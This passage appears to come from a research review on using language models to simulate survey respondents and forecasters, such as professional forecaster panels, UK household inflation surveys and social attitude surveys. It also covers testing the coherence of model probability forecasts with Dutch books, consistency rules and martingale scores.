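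The model's training text and the headlines it is given can also come from different periods. About 60% of the training data for GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5, came from a collection of web pages that began in the 2000s. When such a model is given a headline from 1984, its answer reflects how people writing much later connected such events. Bybee expects future work to use models trained or adapted on the writing of particular groups. This would help with both problems if enough of that writing survives.

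Generated expectations are hardest to validate for periods without surveys, which is where they would be most useful. Bybee extended the series back to 1900 with articles from the *New York Times*, using a smaller model trained to reproduce GPT-3.5's answers. Most of that period has no surveys to compare the series with. A measure of sentiment built from it falls sharply in the Panic of 1907 and the crash of 1929, which is reassuring, but this is an easy test because the headlines in those months were plainly bad.

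### Simulating the professional forecasters

Another way to specify the group is to describe its members to the model. *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2024) did this for the US survey. The survey's organisers publish the forecasts anonymously but thank most participants by name, so the researchers could look up their education, employers, job titles and countries of origin. They had GPT-4o mini complete the survey as each of these people for every quarter from 1999 to 2023. The prompt also contained the economic data available at the time and the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter.

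The simulated medians were often close to those of the human panel. For consumer price inflation, the two differed by 0.3 percentage points one quarter ahead and by 0.01 points four quarters ahead. The simulated forecasts were also more accurate for many quantities. For unemployment in the current quarter, their average error was 0.31 points, compared with 0.38 for the human panel.

Simulated forecasts can be more accurate than a human panel's and still be a poor guide to what the panel expected. While short-term interest rates were close to zero after the financial crisis, the human panel forecast that they would rise within a year. The simulated forecasts stayed near zero until rates began to rise in 2015. They were right more often, but would have misled anyone who used them to learn what economists expected in those years. They may also have been accurate because the model's training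 data showed that rates stayed low. In a test on 2024, after the model's training cutoff, the human median was more accurate for unemployment, inflation and short-term interest rates at every horizon tested. Four quarters are too few to prove much, but for unemployment this reversed the earlier result, in which the model was more accurate.

Hansen and colleagues also removed information from the prompt step by step. The table gives the error for the current quarter as a multiple of the error with the full prompt.

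| Information in the prompt | Average of 22 quantities | Unemployment | Consumer price inflation | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, current data and past medians | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Current data and past medians | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Past medians only | 1.31 | 1.20 | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| None of these | 8.88 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 7.57 |

Removing the personas made little difference, but removing both the past medians and the data made the average error almost nine times as large. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the medians contain human experts' private insight and intuition, which the data lack.

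The experiment doesn't establish this, because no version of the prompt had current data without the medians. The last step removed the medians, which were the only numbers left. For a quantity such as real GDP, which the survey measures in billions of dollars at the prices of some base year, the model then had to guess the scale as well as the change. Two categories of government spending account for more than half of the total behind the 8.88, and the median multiple is about 2.8. For unemployment and inflation, where the scale is obvious, removing the medians did almost no harm. Much of what the medians supplied may therefore have been scale rather than expert intuition.

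The same problem affects a test of the model's memory. When asked to recall the true figures instead of forecasting them, the model made errors that were on average 17 times as large as its forecasting errors. Hansen and colleagues take this as evidence against a leak. But the model's recall was about as accurate as its forecasts for unemployment and inflation, and slightly more accurate for short-term interest rates.

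Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, tested personas on a much larger scale. They selected 2,368 descriptions of economic experts from a public collection. GPT-4o then answered the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters as each expert, for 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to 2025. For comparison, they ran the prompt 100 times per round without a persona. The average errors with and without personas differed by 0.01 percentage points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.31).

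The personas also hardly disagreed with one another. For the following year's inflation, the standard deviation of forecasts was typically 0.24 points in the human panel and 0.04 among the personas, and the middle half of the personas usually gave exactly the same figure. The simulated median was still about as accurate as the human one, with an average error of 0.95 points for the following year's inflation before 2024, compared with 1.00. Comparing only the medians would not have shown that the simulated panel was close to one forecaster answering thousands of times.

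### Forming an expectation or repeating one

Iadisernia and Camassa also included the previous round's median forecasts in the prompt. In the round for early 2013, for example, the prompt included the panel's earlier forecasts of 1.8% inflation for 2013 and 2014 and 1.9% for 2015, the same years the model had to forecast. Professional forecasts change slowly, so a program that copied these numbers would come close to the new survey without forming any expectation. For long-term inflation, the simulated and human forecasts had equal errors in 84% of cases. Copying would produce many such ties, but so would a reasonable belief that inflation would return to the central bank's target of about 2%.

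Some evidence suggests that the model was not simply copying survey forecasts. Hansen and colleagues report in a summary of their study that their simulated panel reproduced both the level of the human forecasts and how they were revised, which a program that only repeated old medians could not do. The simulated panel's interest rate forecasts after the financial crisis also differed from what the human panel had been predicting.

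A fair test would compare the model with a program that repeats last quarter's median forecast for the same date. Researchers should credit the model only for predicting how the new survey differs from the old one. They could also alter the past medians in the prompt to measure how much the model's forecast depends on them. If changing a median from 2% to 3%, with everything else left the same, raised the model's forecast from 2.1% to 2.9%, the forecast would have risen by 80% of the increase in the median.

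A high figure would not disqualify the model as an imitation of human forecasters. They can read the previous survey too, and many probably stay close to it, for good reasons or out of caution. Judging the imitation would require a similar experiment with people, to see whether they rely on the old median as much as the model does. An answer that mostly repeats the median in the prompt is less useful as a measure of the model's own belief, because it reveals little about what the model would have expected without seeing that number.

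### Checking against outcomes and people together

In *Modeling Story Expectations to Understand Engagement*, Fong and Gui (2024) have a language model write several possible continuations from a given point in a story, and use them to represent what a reader might expect there. They check these generated expectations against both a survey of readers and what the story's author wrote next.

The two checks may agree for most chapters, since stories often develop roughly as readers expect, but they disagree when the plot surprises readers. If a detective novel reveals an unlikely murderer, continuations that name the real culprit predict the book well but misrepresent what readers expected, and the reverse is true of continuations that name the obvious suspect.

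## Predicting the answers of particular people and groups

Survey averages, such as those that Bybee compared with generated expectations, are a weak test of whether a model can stand in for people, because very different sets of answers can share an average. Suppose four people say how much prices rose last year, and three simulations try to reproduce their answers:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Average | Average error |
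|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 1% | 3% | 5% | 11% | 5% | |
| Same answer for everyone | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 3 points |
| Right answers, wrong people | 11% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 5% | 6 points |
| Close to each person | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 0.5 points |

All three simulations have the right average. The one that mixes up the people also has exactly the right spread, but it has the largest errors. A central bank could use any of them to estimate the average. To learn whether poorer households expect more inflation, or how Dev would react to a rise in interest rates, it needs a simulation that more closely matches particular groups or people.

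### British households in the inflation surge

Anesti and colleagues compared their simulated households with real ones overall, by group and person by person. They chose a temperature of 1.5 because it best matched the overall distribution of answers in the November 2022 survey. They then tested the model on the February 2023 survey, which had 4,472 respondents. On average, the simulated households put current inflation at 9.4% and the real ones put it at 8.6%, while the official rate was 9.2%. The standard deviations were also close, at 5.0 percentage points for the simulated households and 4.9 for the real ones.

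The model did this only when the prompt included recent inflation rates. Without them, its average was 2.7%, about what one would expect from training data that ended in 2021. The good match in the spread is also less impressive than it looks, because part of it came from personas who answered that prices had fallen, although the prompt put food inflation at 17% and energy inflation at 88%. At temperature zero, the same personas had mostly chosen large increases.

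The match was worse for future inflation. Real households expected inflation of 5.1% in a year's time and 3.9% in five years, while simulated households expected 6.1% and 5.4%.

To compare groups, Anesti and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic raised or lowered the answers, holding the others fixed. They focused on answers generated at temperature zero, which contained less random noise. The table gives some of the estimated differences in percentage points, alongside official estimates of the differences in the inflation that the groups actually faced.

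| Comparison | Real households | Model | Official estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright owners against council tenants | −0.59 | −0.99 | −1.39 |
| Mortgage holders against council tenants | −0.10 | −1.26 | −1.54 |
| Upper-middle class against working class | −0.75 | −0.80 | −0.62 |
| Aged 55–64 against 16–24 | +5.02 | −0.43 | −0.58 |
| Women against men | +0.04 | +0.73 | not available |

The model did well on social class and got the direction right for housing, but it was badly wrong on age. Real respondents in their late fifties gave answers five points higher than the youngest adults did, perhaps because they remembered earlier periods of high inflation, whereas the model's answers were slightly lower for the older group. The result for women may reflect a stereotype. Surveys in most countries have found that women report higher inflation than men, and the model reproduced that pattern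 for a sample that didn't have it.

For age, the model matched the official figures rather than the households. This would suit someone studying the inflation that older people face, but it would seriously mislead someone studying what older people believe about inflation. Anesti and colleagues suggest that researchers who only want economy-wide figures can tolerate errors about groups, but that such errors may be unacceptable, unless someone can correct them, when the results inform decisions that affect those groups.

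### A reasonable average from unreasonable parts

Anesti and colleagues also changed each component's inflation rate in the prompt, one at a time, to see how much the model's answer changed. If the model calculated inflation as statisticians do, an extra percentage point of food inflation would raise its answer by food's share of the index. They then switched the components on and off in every combination and averaged the effects to measure how much each contributed to the answer for February 2023.

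| Prices | Share of the index | Rise in the answer per extra point | Contribution implied by the index shares | Contribution to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 0.17 | 0.68 | 2.4 points | 6.2 points |
| Energy | 0.04 | 0.15 | 3.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Everything else | 0.79 | 0.77 | 3.9 points | 1.8 points |

The model reacted to food prices four times as strongly as their share would justify. Its answer hardly moved until the rate for "everything else" passed 2%, so the total contribution from that rate was less than half of what it should have been, even though the reaction looks right in the middle column. Food added about 3.8 points too much and the other components about 3.0 too little, so the errors largely cancelled out. Once food inflation was very high, raising it further no longer consistently raised the answer.

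People overreact to food prices too. When Anesti and colleagues related past survey averages to price components, an extra point of food and restaurant inflation was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in perceived inflation, nearly twice the share of those items in the index. The model therefore seems to exaggerate a real human tendency. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from changing a prompt and the other from two decades of surveys in which many things changed at once.

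Newer, better models were unsuitable for repeating the exercise because they had learned about the surge. When Anesti and colleagues removed the inflation rates from the prompt and put the question to successive OpenAI models, the average answer rose by about 3 percentage points for each year later that a model was released. Even models with the same stated cutoff of September 2021 showed the trend, and the researchers suspect that later training on users' preferences had given these models newer information. They also tried six open models with suitably old training data, but these often failed to choose one of the options, and one replied that "risen by 13-14%" might be a typo.

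### How much a description can predict

The personas were very poor at matching particular people. In February 2023, the correlation between personas' answers about current inflation and those of the people they imitated was 0.03 at temperature zero and −0.01 at temperature 1.5. For expected inflation, it was never above 0.07. The temperature that gave the best overall distribution did not improve the match with individuals.

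Even a good model may correlate weakly with individual answers, because age, income and housing leave out most of what shapes a person's opinion. If these characteristics account for a share R² of the variation in people's answers, a model that knew the exact average for every type of person would have a correlation of √R² with individual answers, the highest possible from those characteristics alone. In the British survey, the characteristics accounted for about 11% of the variation in perceived inflation, so the maximum was roughly √0.11, or 0.33. The model's correlation was less than a tenth of that. Its mistake about age probably explains much of the gap, since age made by far the largest difference to real answers.

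*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) applies a similar comparison to 14,000 synthetic respondents, each built from the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average for people with the same attributes, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the matched person's answers. Real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with those averages.

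If a model's predictions carry information about a person only through the group average, their correlation with that person's answers should equal their correlation with the average multiplied by the person's own correlation with the average. For Gemini this gives 0.59 × 0.44, or 0.26, close to the observed 0.28. For GPT-5-mini it gives 0.24, compared with an observed 0.26. Nearly all of the agreement with individuals can therefore come from an imperfect estimate of how the typical person with those attributes answers.

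More information about a person should raise the maximum accuracy of predictions about them. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes an experiment by Park and colleagues, who gave models two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The resulting agents reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, an agent at that level would get 68% of all the answers right. Such results seem hard to obtain. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins" did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they imitated.

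### Predicting a household's next answer

A person's previous answers are often the most useful information for predicting new ones. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) has 32 prediction tasks drawn from six US household surveys, covering spending, income, work, housing and expectations about the economy. In most tasks, the prompt described a household, its recent history and the state of the economy, and asked what the household would report next.

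The simplest competitor was a *no-change forecast*, which repeats the household's last answer. For numerical questions, Huang and colleagues measured

relative error = total error of the model / total error of the no-change forecast,

so any figure below 1 is an improvement. Of the 13 language models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best with 0.878, a reduction in error of 12.2%. A conventional statistical method did better still, with 0.811. It combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and Huang and colleagues trained it separately for each task on as many as 400,000 examples. The language model had no such training, so its result is respectable. On questions with categories for answers, and on those that asked for probabilities, the two were too close to separate.

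Yet no model, including those two, beat the no-change forecast on the probabilities that people stated, such as the chance that inflation would fall in a given range. In the four main tasks of this kind, 26.9% of the answers exactly repeated the household's previous report. The no-change forecast is perfect in those cases, so a model that adjusts the previous answer even slightly does worse on them.

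Suppose that 27 of 100 people give the same answer as before, and a model misses each of those answers by 0.10 on Huang and colleagues' scale, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no overlap. To be as accurate overall as reusing everyone's old answer, the model must improve on the old answer by an average of 0.037 for the other 73 people. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 improved on the old answers where people had changed them, but not by enough to offset their errors where people had not.

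The models also misjudged some reactions badly. In one task, the median household said it would spend or donate 5% of a permanent 10% rise in income, while three leading models predicted 30–40%. In another, about half of a group of unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but the same three models predicted that 94–100% would be.

The second error shows how predicting individuals can conflict with simulating a population. If every worker has a 55% chance of remaining unemployed, "still unemployed" is the best single guess for each of them, but a simulation that used these guesses would contain no one who found a job. A researcher who wants a realistic labour market should ask the model for probabilities and draw the outcomes at random. This works only if the probabilities are good.

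Huang and colleagues found no large, systematic loss of accuracy on numerical questions when they used survey data released after 16 February 2026, later than most of the models' training data. For Fable 5.1, whose cutoff was June 2026, they had only 454 answers from July onwards, covering nine of the tasks. These results are reasonable evidence that the models had not memorised the answers. Memorisation was never very likely, since few web pages discuss what one anonymous household spent on food. More subtly, the models may still have benefited from hindsight, because the economic figures in the prompts included revisions that were not yet available at the time.

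Training on household data helped a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. After training, and with 16 predictions averaged, its relative error on the main numerical tasks fell from 1.11 to 0.87, slightly better than Fable 5.1's 0.89. On tasks about responses to policies and shocks, which the training had left out, its error fell from 1.31 to 1.13. The improvement therefore generalises, as Huang and colleagues argue, but the model's predictions on these tasks are still worse than assuming that households do not respond at all.

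### Reproducing the effects of experiments

An experiment compares people who receive some information with similar people who don't. The effect is the difference between the two groups' answers, so a model can predict it correctly while being wrong about the level of answers in both groups.

Wu, Xi and Xie (2025, *LLM Survey Framework*) tried to reproduce an experiment that Weber and colleagues ran on American households in ten rounds between 2018 and 2023. Participants forecast inflation, received either no information or a fact such as the Federal Reserve's 2% target, and then forecast inflation again. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to simulate 200 personas going through the same steps. They could test each persona both with and without the information, which is impossible with a real person and removes one source of noise.

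The main measure was how much the information reduced people's reliance on their earlier view. Suppose that each extra point in the initial expectation goes with an extra 0.8 points in the final forecast among people who read nothing, but only 0.4 points among those who read about the target. The measure is then (0.4 − 0.8)/0.8, or −0.5. A value of −1 would mean that earlier views no longer mattered, and 0 would mean that people relied on them as much as those who read nothing.

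Weber and colleagues had found that information made a large difference when inflation was low and much less when it was high, and the personas showed the same broad pattern. The agreement from round to round was less convincing:

| Information | Rounds | Correlation between model and human effects |
|---|---|---|
| Recent inflation | 10 | 0.62 |
| The Federal Reserve's target | 7 | 0.71 |
| The Federal Reserve's forecast | 6 | −0.24 |
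| All combined | 23 | 0.31 |

With so few rounds, none of these correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level. In later slides, Wu and colleagues report combined correlations of 0.22 with a new set of personas and 0.26 with GPT-5.1.

Wu and colleagues attribute the negative result to noise in the human survey, partly because the model's effects followed the inflation rate more regularly than people's did. They may be right, but a model applying a simple rule, such as "react less when inflation is high", would also look more regular than people, and that regularity would be a fault. Hindsight is also a risk, because only an instruction in the prompt kept the model from using information about later years. They checked that personas in August 2001 denied knowing of the 9/11 attacks, but denying an event at the right time requires information about when it happened.

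A much larger test, led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar according to Bickley, appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. According to taz's *Der berechenbare Mensch*, the researchers gave GPT-4 the designs of 70 American survey experiments with more than 119,000 participants, and invented profiles specifying age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology. They compared the simulated effects with the real ones. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, as good as human forecasters or better. The published study also found high correlations for experiments that were not public before the model's cutoff, so memory of published results is unlikely to be the main explanation.

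However, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation does not measure this error, since predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with effects of 1, 2 and 3. A user who knew of the problem could correct for it by halving the predictions. People who forecast the results also exaggerated the effects. The predictions were considerably less accurate for a separate set of 15 large studies.

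Correctly predicting an average effect is also weak evidence that a model can predict who responds. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 that recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the *interactions*, in which the size of one effect depends on something else, such as the participant's age. A model could correctly predict that a message raises support for a policy by two points on average but be wrong about whether young or old people changed their minds.

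### How attitudes hang together

A simulation's answers to single questions can look right even when the combinations of answers are wrong. Suppose half the population supports each of two policies. Among real people, 30% support both, 30% support neither and 40% support just one. In a simulation, the figures might be 45%, 45% and 10%. Support for each policy is still 50%, but someone using the simulation to look for voters with mixed views would find a quarter as many as there really are.

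In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared how strongly answers to 52 questions were correlated in simulations by 28 models and in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. A single underlying dimension accounted for much more of the variation in the simulated answers than in people's answers, and the simulated answers lacked the weaker patterns that cut across it. Among respondents with the same demographic traits, the correlations weakened far more for the models than for people. The simulated answers were apparently correlated largely because each followed from the demographic description given to the model.

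*Answering the persona, not the person* reports something similar for Europe, where the synthetic answers varied along about five effective dimensions and the human answers along nearly ten. Answers to fifteen unrelated questions would vary along fifteen dimensions.

Raising the temperature is a poor way to make the answers more varied, because it adds noise that weakens all the correlations between them, including the real ones. In the British study, the correlation between people's inflation expectations for one and five years ahead was 0.50. The model's was 0.64 at temperature zero and 0.20 at 1.5.

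These results limit what we can conclude from the successful experiments. A model may accurately reproduce how a typical conservative or pensioner reacts to a message, which is enough to predict many average effects. But researchers who want to study how one belief depends on another need the cross-cutting patterns that Barrie and Cerina found missing.

### Errors in the survey itself

A mismatch can also come from the survey. In the British data, everyone who thought prices had risen by more than 15% is counted as 15.5%, whether they had 16% or 40% in mind. Someone who thinks inflation is about 7% may say 5% or 10% because those are round numbers. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. The University of Michigan asks for a single figure for the change in prices, while the New York Federal Reserve asks for the probability of each of several ranges, so one person could give noticeably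 different answers to the two.

Noise in people's answers limits the correlation that even a perfect model could achieve. If two answers that the same person gives to a question within a short time have a correlation of r, predictions that match the person's underlying view exactly would have a correlation of only √r with either answer. If r is 0.64, for example, the highest achievable correlation is 0.8.

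Noise alone can't explain the individual results from the British study. To reduce a perfect match to 0.03, r would have to be about 0.001, meaning people answered almost at random. But their answers about current inflation correlated at 0.43 with their expectations for the next year. Noise that severe would have ruled out such a correlation, unless the same errors affected both questions.

Noise is a more serious concern for the exact repeats in HouseholdBench. A person who says "50%" in both March and April may have a stable belief, or may say "50%" whenever they are unsure. The no-change forecast gets full credit in both cases. A model that estimated what the person really thought could score worse than the no-change forecast, and researchers could not tell why from the survey alone.

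### The model's own belief

Close agreement between a model's predictions and survey results shows that the model contains information about how people answer, but not that it shares their beliefs. A pollster can predict the votes of people they disagree with.

The spread of the simulated answers is also a poor guide to the model's uncertainty. If 200 personas give answers between 2% and 10%, the range represents disagreement among people, and the model's own estimate could be much more or less precise. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) warns more generally against treating such answers as draws from a stable distribution, because a language model does not maintain a set of beliefs and update it with each new prompt. Survey comparisons cannot settle that claim either way.

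Disagreement with a survey can also have more than one cause. The simulated pensioners and students gave answers closer to the official figures than to real people's. The model's own estimate of who faced higher inflation may have influenced the answers it gave in those roles, or it may not have known that older people report higher inflation. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking the model directly, without a persona, how answers to the survey differ by age. If it correctly answered that older people give higher figures, the error would lie in how it played the personas rather than in what it knew about people.

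## Checking a model's forecasts against one another

Comparing a model's forecasts with one another can reveal faults without any outcome or survey data. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that inflation will exceed 3% next year and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that it will not. Someone betting on these forecasts would pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if inflation exceeds 3%, and another $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets would cost $1.20 and return $1, a loss of $0.20 whatever happens. If the model had answered 40% both times, the bettor would sell both tickets for $0.80 and have to pay out $1, again losing $0.20.

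A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a trader can make a Dutch book against a set of stated probabilities exactly when no single probability distribution fits them all. If one does fit, the probabilities are *coherent*. The model places no real bets, so it doesn't matter whether it wants money. The size of the guaranteed loss measures how badly the model's answers fit together, and a researcher can calculate it on the day of the forecast, even for a question about 2036.

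### Ten rules and two measures

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models against ten rules of probability.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| And | P(A and B) is no more than the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
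| Or | P(A or B) is no less than the larger of P(A) and P(B), and no more than their sum |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

The starting set was 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o then wrote the related questions. For rules with more than one event, it also rated how relevant the events were to each other, which kept out questions such as what SpaceX would be worth if Sri Lanka grew more rice. A further check discarded questions that lacked the intended logical relation. If that check missed a flaw, such as a changed deadline, a consistent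 model could still fail the test.

Paleka and colleagues also measured how serious each violation was. If prices were fixed, a trader could repeat a Dutch book forever and make unlimited profit from even the slightest inconsistency. Their *arbitrage measure* therefore assumes that prices move as the trader buys. A trader who moves a price from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not. The measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee.

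When the model says 60% to both an event and its opposite, the trader's best plan is to move both prices to 50%. If the event happens, the trader loses ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, on the event and gains ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.223, on its opposite. The profit is 0.041, and it is the same if the event does not happen. For stated probabilities a and b, the general formula is

profit = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

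Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. A trader would make about 0.01 if the model gave an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they yield 0.057. The larger figure seems right, since the model put the chance of the opposite at 1% in one answer and implied 11% in the other.

The *frequentist measure* allows for noise. It imagines a forecaster that simulates the future n times and reports how often each event occurs. Such a forecaster would break the rules slightly by chance, even if its simulator were coherent. For the negation rule the measure is

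|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)),

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Two answers of 60% give 0.29. With 400 simulations, which is the tolerance that Paleka and colleagues chose, that is almost six standard deviations from what a coherent simulator should produce.

### Consistency and accuracy

OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, broke the negation rule on 58% of the question pairs from forecasting sites and the paraphrase rule on 56%. Paleka and colleagues then compared the average violations of about a dozen forecasters with their later Brier scores. A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. These are some of the results for the frequentist measure:

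| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| But | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Negation | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Or | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten combined | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Consistency seems to carry some information beyond a model's general ability. Better models may be better at everything, including probability, but the forecasters' errors on a general knowledge test had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. The figures for single rules are uncertain because there were so few forecasters, many of them built on the same models, and the negative figures could easily be due to chance.

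Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to remove violations of a consistency rule. The answers became more consistent on that rule, but their accuracy and their consistency on the other rules did not reliably improve.

For any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a better (lower) average Brier score whatever happens. If a model assigns 60% to both an event and its opposite, one forecast scores 0.16 and the other 0.36, an average of 0.26. Changing both to 50% guarantees an average of 0.25. But the gain is small and applies only to the average. If the event happens, the score of the forecast for the event itself worsens from 0.16 to 0.25.

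### Newer models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They showed each model 60 days of a share's returns and asked about the next day's return, using 100 combinations of share and date from late 2025. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session. They then used a computer to search for the most profitable Dutch book across all 14 answers, so they did not have to choose a list of rules to check.

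In one case the model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to either. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. A trader who bets a third of a dollar on each of the small moves and a third against the combined event makes 1.1 cents for certain. This profit per dollar staked is also useful for thinking about belief, because it equals the smallest error, in probability, that at least one of the answers must contain if some coherent distribution lies behind them all. Here at least one of the three answers must be off by at least 1.1 percentage points.

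The average ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 19.9 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This supports the earlier finding with better models and a different kind of question. Some of the models may have seen the share prices in training, which would improve both scores, since a model that remembered every outcome would also be perfectly coherent. The narrow range of Brier scores suggests that none of them remembered much.

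Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. Irrelevant remarks made its answers less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. In one of the most disruptive remarks, a user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". This could pull the answers for both an event and its opposite towards 70%, so that they add up to more than 100%. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

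Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed almost all the incoherence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions based on ForecastBench. When they asked related questions in separate chats, the three models they tested gave incoherent answers in more than half of the cases for almost every rule. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of incoherence fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 gave incoherent answers in one case out of 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a lasting representation that their separate answers share.

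Asking related questions in separate chats is a better test of belief than asking them in the same chat, because a model that has just printed "62%" can answer the opposite question by subtracting from 100, whether or not it believes the 62%. But systems that combine the separate answers have to deal with any inconsistency between them. Kotawala (2026) gives an example with four outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Their probabilities were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which are unremarkable individually but add up to 2.5 instead of 1. Three obvious remedies, including a prompt about how the outcomes fit together, failed or made things worse.

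### Expecting to change one's mind

The last rule in the table of ten, also called the *law of iterated expectation*, connects a forecast with what the forecaster would say after learning more. Suppose a model puts the chance of an oil price rise at 40%. It gives inflation above 3% a probability of 85% if oil rises and 60% otherwise. Out of 100 equally likely futures, oil rises in 40, and inflation exceeds 3% in 34 of those. In the other 60, inflation exceeds 3% in 36. That makes 70 in total, so the model's forecast today has to be 70%:

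0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.70.

A researcher can catch some violations without knowing the probability of an oil price rise. If the two conditional forecasts were 90% and 80%, an unconditional forecast of 70% would be incoherent, because a weighted average of 90% and 80% must lie between them.

It follows that a forecaster should not expect its forecast to rise or fall on average, which is known as the *martingale rule*. Once the news about oil arrives, the forecast of 70% will rise by 15 points with a probability of 40% or fall by 10 points with a probability of 60%. The average change is 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 10 = 0. The forecaster is certain to revise the forecast, but if it expected the revisions to average above or below zero, it should have changed the forecast already.

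The rule allows a forecaster to predict the direction of a revision, as long as the average expected change is zero. Someone who gives an event a 95% chance thinks the forecast has a 95% chance of rising by 5 points once the outcome is known, and a 5% chance of falling by 95 points. These changes average to zero, even though a rise is much more likely. People often describe the rule more loosely as a ban on predicting the direction of a revision, which is not quite right.

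He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the rule to a model's reasoning. They treated the opening of an answer as the prior belief and its end as the posterior. A separate judge model read the text and rated each belief from 0 to 1. They then estimated

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + noise.

The score is β₁, which should be zero. If it were 0.1, forecasts that started at 80% would rise 6 points more, on average, than those that started at 20%. He et al. call a positive score *belief entrenchment*, because the reasoning tends to strengthen the model's initial view. They found it across many models and prompts, on forecasting questions, contested moral and political questions, and decisions about which research papers a conference would accept.

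The score depends on how well calibrated the model's opening forecasts are, as well as on how the model reasons. The martingale rule applies to the changes a forecaster expects, but the regression measures the changes that actually occur. Suppose a model says 60% about events that happen 80% of the time, and 40% about events that happen 20% of the time. When it learns the outcomes, the 60% forecasts rise by 20 points on average and the 40% forecasts fall by 20, even if it responds to the evidence perfectly. The score would be 2 without any entrenchment. To rule this out, a researcher has to assume that the opening forecasts were well calibrated, which is much like assuming rational expectations.

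He et al. found that, where outcomes were available, higher scores went with less accurate forecasts. We would expect the opposite if the reasoning had only been correcting forecasts that started out too cautious. Entrenchment therefore seems the more likely explanation, at least for the forecasting questions.

Other studies have found different departures from the rule. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, a 2026 study of models searching for the best option in biochemical data, also inferred the models' beliefs from their reasoning, but found that the models overreacted to new results. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tested the rule without new evidence by having a model answer the same question repeatedly. The model's probabilities drifted systematically at first and settled only after enough repetitions, even though its own earlier answers should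 not have changed them.

### Updating on evidence

The martingale rule constrains the average revision, while *Bayes' rule* determines how far each piece of evidence should move a forecast. Suppose a model forecasts a 70% chance that inflation will exceed 3%, which is odds of 7 to 3. If a news report is twice as likely to appear when inflation is going to exceed 3% as when it is not, the odds should double to 14 to 3, or about 82%.

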